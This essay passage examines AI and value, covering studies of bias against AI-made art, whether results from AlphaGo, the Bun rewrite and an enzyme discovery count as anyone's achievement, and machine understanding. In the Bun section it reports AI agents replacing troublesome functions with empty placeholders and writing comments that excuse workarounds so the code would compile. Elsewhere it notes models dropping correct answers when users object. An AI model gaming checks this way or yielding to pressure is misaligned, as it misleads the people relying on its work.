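Researchers have tested how far ordinary judgements follow the formalist or Dutton. Some studies hide who made the work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages by writers from leading American creative writing programmes with passages by three AI models from 2024. Each passage imitated one of 50 celebrated authors and was at most 450 words long. Twenty-eight readers with the same literary training as the writers, and 516 college-educated readers without it, judged the passages in pairs without names.

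When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human prose. Their odds ratio for choosing the AI passage as better written was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. The other readers tended to prefer the AI prose, with an odds ratio of 1.82. After the researchers further trained one of the models, ChatGPT, on the complete works of individual authors, both groups preferred the AI passages. The estimated chance of choosing them for quality was 58% among the trained readers and 70% among the others.

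The trained readers judged the first batch harshly but came to favor the second without knowing what it was, which gives formalists some support. They disliked the first batch partly because of a fault visible in the text, its density of clichés. But the result covers only short imitations, which are a narrow test of literature. It is also unclear how well the general readers' verdict reflects quality, since their agreement with one another on the first batch was barely above chance.

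### What changes when people learn who the maker is

A second kind of experiment keeps the work the same and changes the name on it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took thirty of these versions in English translation and asked GPT-4 to retell the story in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better fitted a given style. Some saw no names, some saw the true names, and some saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

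| Share choosing the GPT-4 passage | No names | True names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points, a fairly small effect (Cohen's *h* of 0.28), and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the prejudice from human culture during training. The question was which passage fitted a style, not which was more beautiful. An author's name shouldn't affect whether a passage fits a style, so the result looks more like bias than a preference for a human touch would.

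The largest body of evidence on enjoyment comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it, at least partly because it seemed less authentic. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, reports that the average drop was 6.2% and that neither humanising the AI nor describing the work as a collaboration reliably reduced it. The team collected its data between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have shifted since.

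Todasco and Cesare (2026), in the more recent *Know Your Author*, gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no name. None of these differences was statistically significant, but this may well be compatible with the penalty that Raj and colleagues found. The average with Claude's name was about 4% below the average with a human's, which is not far from that penalty, and Todasco and Cesare say that their sample could detect only medium-sized effects.

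The name did clearly change how much work readers thought the story had taken. For the same text, the typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for Claude. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more. The painter James Whistler, quoted in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), supposedly said that "An artist is not paid for his labor but for his vision". These readers seem to have given some credit for the labour too, though a correlation can't show that the estimate caused the enjoyment.

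The effect of telling viewers that an AI made a picture varies from study to study. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 (PsyPost, *Bias against AI art is so deep*). Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on viewers' perceptions, emotions and evaluations, and a moderate negative effect on what they took the work to mean and what they knew about it. An older experiment with only AI-made images also found that the label made little difference to how likeable or beautiful people thought the pictures were (The Decoder, *People like human art more than AI art but it's complicated*). If this pattern holds, it fits the idea, suggested by the Liszt recording, that the maker matters less to how a thing looks than to what we think somebody was doing in making it. De Rooij also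 found so much unexplained variation that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see art.

### When people have to guess

Most pictures reach people without a reliable label, so people form their own beliefs about who made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which readers of a blog tried to tell 26 AI-generated pictures from 24 human ones. The median reader got 60% right. Of the 11,123 people who took part, 9,152 named a favourite that they had also judged to be human or AI. 76.6% of them believed that a human had made their favourite, while other people believed this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, the gap was 22.1 percentage points, and it was almost the same whether a human or an AI had made the favourite.

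Even among people who said they loathed AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did so thought a human had made it. Yet this group was slightly better than other people at recognising AI pictures overall.

Participants may have enjoyed a picture more because they believed a person had made it, or they may have been moved by it and inferred that a person had made it, which Chen and colleagues call the "beauty-is-human" inference. The data fit both explanations, and nobody preregistered the analysis. The organiser had also screened out pictures with obvious defects, so the AI pictures in the test were better than typical ones.

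Poetry shows much the same pattern. Chen and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of calling the poem human, even though the AI poems had higher average ratings. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, readers rated AI poems at least as highly as human ones. But poems they *believed* to be by AI averaged 1.6 for imaginativeness, against 2.5 for poems they believed to be human. The Czech researchers also note that liking a poem may lead readers to credit it to a person, rather than the reverse.

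### Why a preference does not settle the question of value

A formalist and a follower of Dutton could read all of these experiments and keep their views. The formalist will say that the blind ratings are the fair ones, and that the fall in ratings once people see the letters "AI" is prejudice. Dutton's follower will say that the later ratings are better informed, because the blind readers, like the man with the Liszt recording, lacked something they needed to know. We can't tell from the ratings whether a change of mind is a bias or a correction. To decide that, we need an argument about whether the maker is relevant, and the experiments were supposed to make that argument unnecessary.

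Moore insisted that calling something good never just means that some group of people has a certain attitude towards it. Tucker made a similar complaint about the pen and the dress. If a survey found that everyone on earth preferred the heap of filth, Moore wouldn't have concluded that it was the better world. A hedonist can take preferences more seriously, since he thinks the viewers' pleasure is what is good. But even he can't rely on ratings alone, because people may rate a picture highly out of respect for the artist or to seem cultured, even if it gives them little pleasure.

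The experiments count against some of the factual claims people use to support judgements of value. Critics of AI art often say that one can see or feel that nobody is behind the picture. The people in Chen and colleagues' study who disliked AI art most would presumably have agreed, but they were wrong about four out of five of their AI-made favourites. So if AI pictures are worth less, it is probably not because they lack something viewers can reliably see. Someone who thinks a picture is worth less simply because nobody struggled over it makes no claim about what viewers can see, so the experiment gives her no reason to change her mind.

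The difference matters when developers train AI models on ratings, as they would probably have to under proposals to align AI with aesthetic values, such as Alice Helliwell's. A picture generator that learned from blind ratings would get better at pleasing people who don't know whether a person or a machine made the pictures. If the raters knew that every picture came from a machine, it might learn to please them in some other way. Either way, the developers would not find out whether the pictures were becoming more beautiful.

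## Whether a machine's result is anyone's achievement

People can reasonably disagree about whether a picture's beauty depends on who made it, but an achievement has to be somebody's. When sound engineers speed up a recording of Liszt, the runs may sound brilliant, but nobody has achieved the feat of playing them that fast. AI systems now write programs and make scientific findings that would plainly be achievements if people had produced them unaided. It is often hard to say whose achievements these are, or whether they are anyone's.

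### Bradford's account

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed theory of achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015). In her summary of it in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she asks first what an achievement is and then why achievements are valuable.

Every achievement has a process that ends in a product, but it must also have something more, since an acorn grows into an oak and the oak is nobody's achievement. The product doesn't have to be worth anything. When Paula Radcliffe ran a marathon in record time, the product was only that she had crossed the finish line.

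The process must also be difficult. Difficulty here is a matter of effort, so it depends on who is doing the task. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has one arm. Learning to drive is an achievement for most people, unlike driving to the shops afterwards.

Finally, the person must cause the product competently. If a man dances for rain until he collapses, and it rains, the rain isn't to his credit, because he was confused about what he was doing. Bradford requires only enough competence to make the success creditable, not a process that would reliably succeed. A runner can deserve her victory over equally fast rivals, and the development of penicillin took a good deal of luck. On Bradford's account, a lottery win already fails for lack of difficulty, because it is unlikely but buying the ticket takes no effort. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), the blog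 of the philosopher John Danaher, calls the win exceptionally difficult and uses it to illustrate the competence condition instead.

Bradford explains the value of achievement through *perfectionism*, the theory that it is good to exercise certain characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists usually emphasise reason, which competence involves. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise whenever they do something difficult. An achievement is worth more if its product is also valuable, as a cure for cancer would be.

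Reaching a summit on foot meets all the conditions. The climb is the process and being on top is the product. The climber has to keep going when she wants to stop and know how to choose a route and ration her oxygen. A helicopter passenger reaches the same spot without exercising much will or reason, and Bradford thinks this is hardly an achievement.

There are other candidates for credit besides the passenger. Landing a helicopter in such thin air may be an achievement for the pilot, and designing one that can do it may be an achievement for the engineers. The helicopter itself is also a candidate, since it carried the passenger up. With AI there is often no equivalent of the pilot, so the remaining candidates are the system, the people who built it and the person who used it.

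### Crediting the system

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. If an unknown teenager had done this, people would have called it one of the great achievements in the history of the game. The best case for crediting the program is that it chose its own moves and didn't win by luck.

AlphaGo went through a process that ended in a product. It may also have been competent, although Bradford treats competence as a kind of knowledge, and some people deny that programs know anything. The main obstacle to calling the result AlphaGo's achievement is that achievements must be difficult, and difficulty requires effort. AlphaGo did an enormous amount of calculation, but a helicopter burns a lot of fuel without making an effort, and effort seems to require someone who could ease off and is tempted to.

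Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, suggest a way around this, although they don't use it to defend machines. They point out that if Mozart composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer, it may be no less of an achievement. If so, AlphaGo's lack of effort might not matter. Someone who follows Bradford could answer that Mozart had already made the effort by practising as a boy, or that an effortless opera can be a wonderful work without being much of an achievement.

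Her explanation of why achievements are valuable gives a better answer. If AlphaGo exercised no will and no reason, its victory would lack what makes achievements good, even if we stretched the word "achievement" to cover it. But if some other system did have a will and could reason, it would be arbitrary to refuse it credit just because perfectionists have mostly written about human beings. The objection to crediting the machine therefore applies to particular machines, and perhaps not to all of them.

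### Crediting the builders

AlphaGo's programmers have a simpler claim to an achievement, because their work meets all of Bradford's conditions. They set out to build a program that could beat the best Go players in the world. This was very hard, and they succeeded because they knew what they were doing.

Danaher and Nyholm object that the program extrapolated its strategies from previous games, and that these strategies surprised its creators as well as professional players. The programmers didn't work out the strategies themselves or write them into the code. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the programmers weren't responsible, in any meaningful sense, for the program's particular winning moves.

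Both claims can be true because they concern different products. A violin teacher can take credit for teaching a pupil to play, but not for the pupil's cadenza. Similarly, building a program that wins at Go was the programmers' achievement, but the program's surprising moves were not.

The more general a system is, the weaker its builders' claim to what it achieves. AlphaGo's programmers were trying to win at Go. The people who train a general AI model have usually never thought about the bug or protein that somebody later uses it to find. They are more like the maker of a good microscope, who deserves credit for the microscope but not for every cell that biologists discover with it.

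### Crediting the user

Architects get credit for buildings although they lay no bricks. Similarly, a person who sets a goal for an AI system, plans the work, and rejects bad output could claim the result as her own. Danaher and Nyholm call this *supervisory* collaboration. Their example is engineers who design a car and leave machines to build it.

However, the user's part can shrink to little more than setting a goal, which is not enough to make the result the user's achievement. The helicopter passenger also set a goal when she chose the mountain, and a duke who asks to look brave in a portrait has set one without painting it.

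One rough test of how much the user contributed is to imagine replacing them with someone who has the same wish but no relevant skill. Another passenger would have reached the summit just as easily, whereas an unskilled climber would probably have turned back. The test usually gives a fair idea, but it can mislead. If a climber's guide would have carried her up had she fainted, an unskilled replacement might also have reached the summit, even though the climber got there by her own effort.

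### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, telling reporters that he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Danaher and Nyholm begin with his retirement and argue that automation will produce *achievement gaps* at work, in which something good happens and nobody seems to deserve the praise. An achievement gap is the positive counterpart of what philosophers call a *responsibility gap*, in which an autonomous machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

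Danaher and Nyholm combine Bradford's account with work on praise by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt. They say that four things affect how great an achievement is:

- the value of the output
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- what it cost her in effort, time, attention and stress
- whether she did it voluntarily

Danaher and Nyholm weigh these factors together rather than treating them as a checklist. Someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint, for example, didn't choose to run it but has still achieved something. Unlike Bradford, they treat cost as relevant but not strictly necessary. They also set aside harmful outcomes, because they find it odd to say that a serial killer who reaches his target has achieved something that could give his life meaning.

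When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker who did it loses the achievements that came with it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep working alongside machines. Those who maintain the machines are like a touring musician's road crew, who matter to the show but don't perform. Others carry out a machine's instructions. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may run all day, but he has no chance to plan anything. An Uber driver no longer has to find passengers or work out the route. If she now has to drive longer hours to earn a decent wage, that doesn't make her work a greater achievement. Supervisors have a better claim to achievement, but there are few of them, and they can lose credit too if the machine works in ways that surprise even its designers.

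The comparison with the road crew seems unfair to some maintenance workers. A man who used to tighten the same bolt four hundred times a day, and now diagnoses faults in the robot that tightens it, probably does work that is more difficult and requires more competence. Danaher and Nyholm are right that he doesn't design the car, but he didn't design it in his old job either.

They consider four remedies and find a weakness in each. Employers could promote other things that make work meaningful, such as autonomy and good company, but these may mean little to someone who staples paper all day, and an automated workplace may have fewer colleagues in it. Firms could preserve a human touch, as when workers add their own carvings to machine-made furniture, but this helps only if customers want the carvings. People could take more pride in what their team achieves, but that may not comfort someone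 who now contributes little to it. People could also look for achievement outside work, in sport, art and family projects, but this fails if machines take over those activities too.

Their own account of cost raises another difficulty for the last remedy. Following Maslen and her colleagues, they say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. But if machines could do everything better, most of the difficulty left to people would be arbitrary, since people could always ask a machine instead. Bradford's theory is more permissive. She accepts that washing clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, though there are usually better things to do, and she points to people who bake their own bread when they could buy better bread. On her view, climbing Everest is still an achievement for someone who could have gone by helicopter.

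The philosopher Daniel Tigard agrees that automation threatens achievement at work. But his reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, argues that the idea of a "gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities and is much less worrying than automation in general. Sedol's case illustrates one ambiguity. He lost the chance to be the best player in the world, whoever gets the credit for AlphaGo. So a worker can have less to be proud of even when no credit is missing and all of it has gone to a programmer in another city.

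Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates a weak claim, that automation may cause some achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may reduce the opportunities for achievement at work overall. He argues against the strong claim by describing situations in which automation makes more meaningful work possible. These examples show that we can't infer an overall loss from the gaps, but they can't alone establish whether such situations outnumber the losses, which is an empirical question about jobs.

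### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version by himself in a year, in a programming language called Zig. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves when they have finished with it, and mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

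Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he moved all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of the AI model Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner discloses that he and others on the team work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness.

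The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed some of this when he found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. So the new version works well enough for daily use. The comparison with human labour comes from Sumner himself, on Bun's own site. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, while the AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, which he says the team has since fixed.

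The process and the product are not in doubt, so on Bradford's account the remaining questions are about difficulty and competence. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate one language into the other, tried the method on three files, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. This took effort, but if his estimate is right, it took roughly a hundredth of the working time the engineers would have needed.

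Sumner's competence is easier to establish. When he started the workflows on all the files, copies of Claude began undoing each other's work within about two minutes, and he had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted the new code to compile into a working program, some copies replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, and long comments excusing workarounds began to appear in the code. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Someone with the same goal but no skill would probably have ended up with a lot of broken code. Willison calls the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* also remarks that it took more than typing a prompt.

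The port therefore seems to be Sumner's achievement, though he shares it with whoever wrote the million or so automatic checks that showed whether the new code behaved like the old. Much of the clever work inside it, however, may be nobody's achievement. Bricklayers get the credit for a building that the architect doesn't, but no people did the equivalent work here. For example, one piece of new code set a software library to close a connection later, but freed the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy of Claude found the fault and proposed the fix. An engineer who had spotted it would have deserved a little credit, and there were many faults like this one.

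The case also gives some support to Scripter. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would realistically have gone on fixing bugs one at a time. If so, using machines didn't deprive three engineers of this achievement, because they would never have started the rewrite.

### The enzyme system

People did far less of the work in a discovery that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the finding, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes.

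According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 to examine more closely. An agent identified a series of short repeats, like those in CRISPR, next to one such gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists at Anthropic wrote the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments.

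The finding is still quite limited. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that the wider system, including the repeats and a second protein, appeared to be new. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the experiments showed the repeats produce small RNA molecules. The experiments didn't show that the enzyme is active or what the system does.

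A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports him as saying that his group had been studying the system for years. He also said that the group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic has said that it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. As of early October, the finding had not been peer reviewed and the dispute was unresolved.

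On Bradford's account, it matters a great deal whether the agents found the pattern independently. If Mestre's results had somehow reached them, they would be like a chess player who wins because someone in the audience whispers the moves, and the credit would belong to the Copenhagen group. If they did find it independently, the search may have been competent, but nobody put much effort into it. Anthropic says this sort of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, but the agents may not have found it as difficult as a scientist would.

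Anthropic's scientists have a weak claim to the discovery as users. Scripps News reports that they asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, a request someone with little training could have typed. They have a better claim as builders, because the same team trains Claude in biology and runs the laboratory. Unlike a microscope maker, they were trying to build a system that finds things of this kind. They can also take credit for the experiments, which they designed and carried out themselves or with colleagues.

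Mestre's claim to an achievement doesn't depend on being first. If two parties climb a mountain from opposite sides and one arrives an hour after the other, arriving second doesn't make its climb any less hard. He may lose recognition and perhaps a job offer, but these are what MacIntyre calls external goods. However, he says he used Claude extensively in his doctoral research, so his credit depends partly on what he used it for.

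If Mestre is right that the findings are essentially the same, the case is close to a controlled comparison. One group reached the result through years of work, and the other ran a search for less than a day. Biologists can use either version in the same ways, so what makes the first more admirable must be how the group reached it.

### Results that are nobody's achievement

Suppose an AI system finds a cure for a disease, but neither the system nor its builders nor its user deserves credit for it. On Bradford's account, the value of a product is separate from the value of the will and reason that went into it, so the cure is worth as much to patients as any other. We can be glad the cure exists without admiring anyone for it, much as we can be glad that Taq polymerase exists. Laboratories use this enzyme to copy DNA, and it came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. Nobody made the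 enzyme, so it isn't anyone's achievement, but finding it and learning to use it were achievements.

When a product has no value by itself, a machine that produces it has produced nothing of value, as when a drone lands on Everest by itself. This may explain why the philosopher Carissa Veliz, whom Danaher and Nyholm quote, said that AlphaGo's victory didn't feel like a win for humanity in the way that conquering a disease does. Curing a disease is good no matter who does it, but winning at Go matters mostly because of the skill and effort it takes. AlphaGo's victory still showed what its programmers could do, and players may learn from its moves, but it lacked most of what people admired in Lee Sedol's victories.

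When a single result has a valuable product, the loss of the achievement seems small, as it did with Hurka's imagined button for curing every disease. The loss could be much larger if machines did every difficult task worth doing, even if each decision to use them was sensible. People could still climb mountains and use washboards, and Bradford would count these as achievements, but they would lack the extra value that a useful product adds.

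## Whether machines can understand or only supply answers

If an AI system finds a cure, the patients need only a drug that works. Their doctors will probably also want to know why it works, partly to improve it and partly out of curiosity. Some philosophers think such understanding is worth more than any number of right answers. If so, a machine that answered nearly every question in a field would still leave out the most valuable part unless it understood the answers itself or helped people understand them.

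### What understanding adds to a right answer

Duncan Pritchard (2010) imagines a father who learns that faulty wiring burned down his house and tells his young son. The boy now knows the cause, because he believes the truth on good authority. But he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

One way to test for the difference is to ask what would have happened if circumstances had changed. The father can work out that the house would probably have survived if the electricity had been off, whereas the boy can only repeat what he heard. For Stephen Grimm, this ability to see how changing one thing would affect another is central to understanding. The ability comes in degrees, since an electrician could answer many more such questions than the father.

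Grimm argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but Pritchard disagrees. Suppose a father learns why a house burned down from the only real fire officer in a street full of people dressed as fire officers for a party. Pritchard thinks the father understands why the house burned down but doesn't know why, because he could easily have asked one of the partygoers instead. Catherine Elgin also separates understanding from true belief. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Yet a student who grasps the law understands gases better than one who has memorised a table of accurate measurements.

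Pritchard argues that understanding has final value because it is an achievement, and achievements are good for their own sake. People often get knowledge from others with little effort, as the boy does, but they have to put an explanation together for themselves. On Bradford's stricter account of achievement, the argument would cover only understanding that is difficult to reach, and not, for example, seeing why a cup fell when the cat pushed it. Grimm discusses a different idea, that the mind of someone who understands reflects how things in the world depend on one another, and so fits the world better than a list of facts would. Elgin takes understanding to be the aim of science.

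We value understanding partly because it helps us predict and repair things, which explains a lot of our interest in wiring. But people also want to understand why the dinosaurs died out, so usefulness doesn't seem to be the only reason we value it.

### Whether passing the test is enough

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands pendulums by asking what would happen with a longer string, without examining the pupil's brain. If understanding is the ability to answer such questions, an AI system that answers them reliably has it, whatever the system is made of. The system or the pupil might have memorised the answers, but we can check by asking about situations new to them. There are too many possible questions for any system to store all the answers, so one that keeps answering new questions correctly must somehow represent how the things it is asked about depend on one another.

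The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written replies convince people outside that he speaks Chinese, although he understands none of it. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics answered that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man inside it doesn't. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. But a rulebook that good would be unimaginably long, so our intuitions about someone who had memorised it may be unreliable.

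Other people think that understanding must be conscious, because it feels like something when an explanation finally makes sense. But this feeling is an unreliable sign of understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to explain how the devices work. People can also understand something without the feeling, as when a mechanic diagnoses an engine correctly while thinking about something else. A better claim is that only a being *capable* of consciousness can understand, but this needs an argument that doesn't rely on the feeling.

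Elgin's work suggests that understanding also requires responsibility. A scientist who understands a theory accepts it for reasons, and her colleagues can fairly criticise her if she ignores evidence against it. Today's AI models often correct a mistake when somebody points it out, but they sometimes also abandon a correct answer when a user objects. This makes it doubtful that they hold their answers for reasons in Elgin's sense. Abandoning correct answers seems to be a fault in particular systems, though, and people also give in to pressure.

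Consciousness may matter more to whether understanding is valuable than to whether a machine can understand. Someone who shares Moore's later view, that anything good in itself includes consciousness, can accept that an unconscious program understands pendulums but still deny that its understanding is good for its own sake.

### Attempts to measure understanding in machines

Researchers have built tests to check whether a model that gives good answers also understands what lies behind them. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The models gave directions that nearly always worked. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained many streets that don't exist. Vafa reported that closing 1% of the streets cut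 accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver who understood the city's layout would normally have found a detour.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked general-purpose AI models to define concepts and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to apply them. One model explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme. The researchers argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. A person who can define a rhyme scheme can usually recognise one, so an examiner needs to ask only a few questions. A machine might pass the same exam while misunderstanding the subject in a way no human would.

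Both studies used models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. The point about exams still holds. It means that we need to test machines more widely than we would test a person, but it doesn't show that machines can't understand.

### Boge's epistemic alignment problem

A machine that understands nothing can still serve human understanding, as a microscope does. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, the philosopher Florian Boge asks when the machine-learning systems that scientists use fail to serve the goods that research aims at. Following Pritchard, he says that a good of inquiry has *epistemically final* value if it is at least sometimes more than a means to another epistemic good. His candidates in science are truth, knowledge and understanding, while simplicity and accurate prediction are valuable as means to these. He leaves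 open whether we ultimately want even the final goods for practical reasons. Which final good comes first depends on the research.

Boge defines the problem as aligning the objectives people give a system with the epistemically final value that the research puts first. He describes these objectives mainly through the system's *loss function*, which measures how far its output is from what its designers want. Training adjusts the system to reduce this number.

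At level one, researchers knowingly give a system an objective that doesn't match the final value. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists who study protein folding want to know which forces determine the shape, how a protein folds so quickly, and how to work out the shape from the amino acid sequence. AlphaFold2 answers only the third question. The main part of its loss function measures how far atoms in the predicted structure are from their positions in the real one, and nothing in it rewards information about how folding happens.

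Boge doesn't find this very worrying, for three reasons:

- AlphaFold2 has given biologists knowledge, which is valuable even if they mainly wanted understanding.
- The third question is a prediction problem, so the program is well aligned with that narrower piece of research.
- The program may have learned something about the physics anyway.

The third reason rests on an experiment by Roney and Ovchinnikov. They gave AlphaFold2 single sequences together with decoy structures, so that it couldn't use its usual evolutionary comparisons between related proteins. The program's confidence still closely tracked how similar each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that the program had learned an energy function, which roughly indicates how likely a protein is to take a given shape. Boge admits that getting this information out of the program may be very hard and wouldn't by itself amount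 to a mechanism.

At level two, researchers don't realise that their objective fails to match the final value. Particle physicists hoped to discover new phenomena with *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. A network trained only on ordinary images should do badly at rebuilding unusual ones, so a bad reconstruction might be a sign of unknown physics. Early tests on simulated jets, sprays of particles from a collision, were promising.

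Finke and colleagues then swapped the two sets of images, and the network, now trained on the supposedly unusual jets, failed to pick out the ordinary ones. The unusual jets in the usual tests had simply been more complex, with more bright pixels, and the loss function had led the network to concentrate on bright pixels. A network that had learned to rebuild complex images could rebuild simple ones too. What the physicists had taken for a detector of novelty was closer to a detector of complexity. Like the question about the electricity, the swap changes one condition and checks whether the answer is still right.

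Boge thinks only level two should worry us, because the system appears to succeed and researchers may follow it in the wrong direction for years. He is right that people can correct a compromise more easily when they know they have made it. But this assumes that the people who choose the objective also want the understanding, and in mathematics it seems they may not be the same people.

### Thurston and the Fields medallists on proof

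William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this was because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and they couldn't learn that from the computer's work. He thought doubts about the theorem had little to do with their unhappiness.

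Thurston also drew on his own experience. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but did little to explain the ideas behind them. Mathematicians began advising one another to stay out of the field because he was solving everything in it, though he believed plenty of interesting questions remained. Later he put much more effort into helping other people think about his subject as he did.

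Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the text, reproduced in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They say the goals of AI companies, which use mathematical problems as a benchmark, are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. Peter Scholze, who also signed, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the "goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics".

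This looks like Boge's level one, since a company that counts solved problems knows what it is counting. His reasons for staying calm partly apply. A true theorem is worth knowing, a solved problem may be exactly what matters to someone testing a model, and people may later be able to extract the ideas from a proof. But the signatories say that extracting them depends on mathematicians who are willing to develop the ideas, and they fear that mass-produced answers will destroy the conditions for such work. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that this can happen even when the person solving the problems is a well-meaning colleague. So a deliberate misalignment can be serious if it drives away the people who would have repaired it.

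The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to others, equally serious, who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He includes himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. Both sides can accept his story about trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and understood that topic much better when he later studied it.

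Gowers is probably right about what motivates mathematicians. That doesn't settle which of the two goods has final value, and perhaps both do.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

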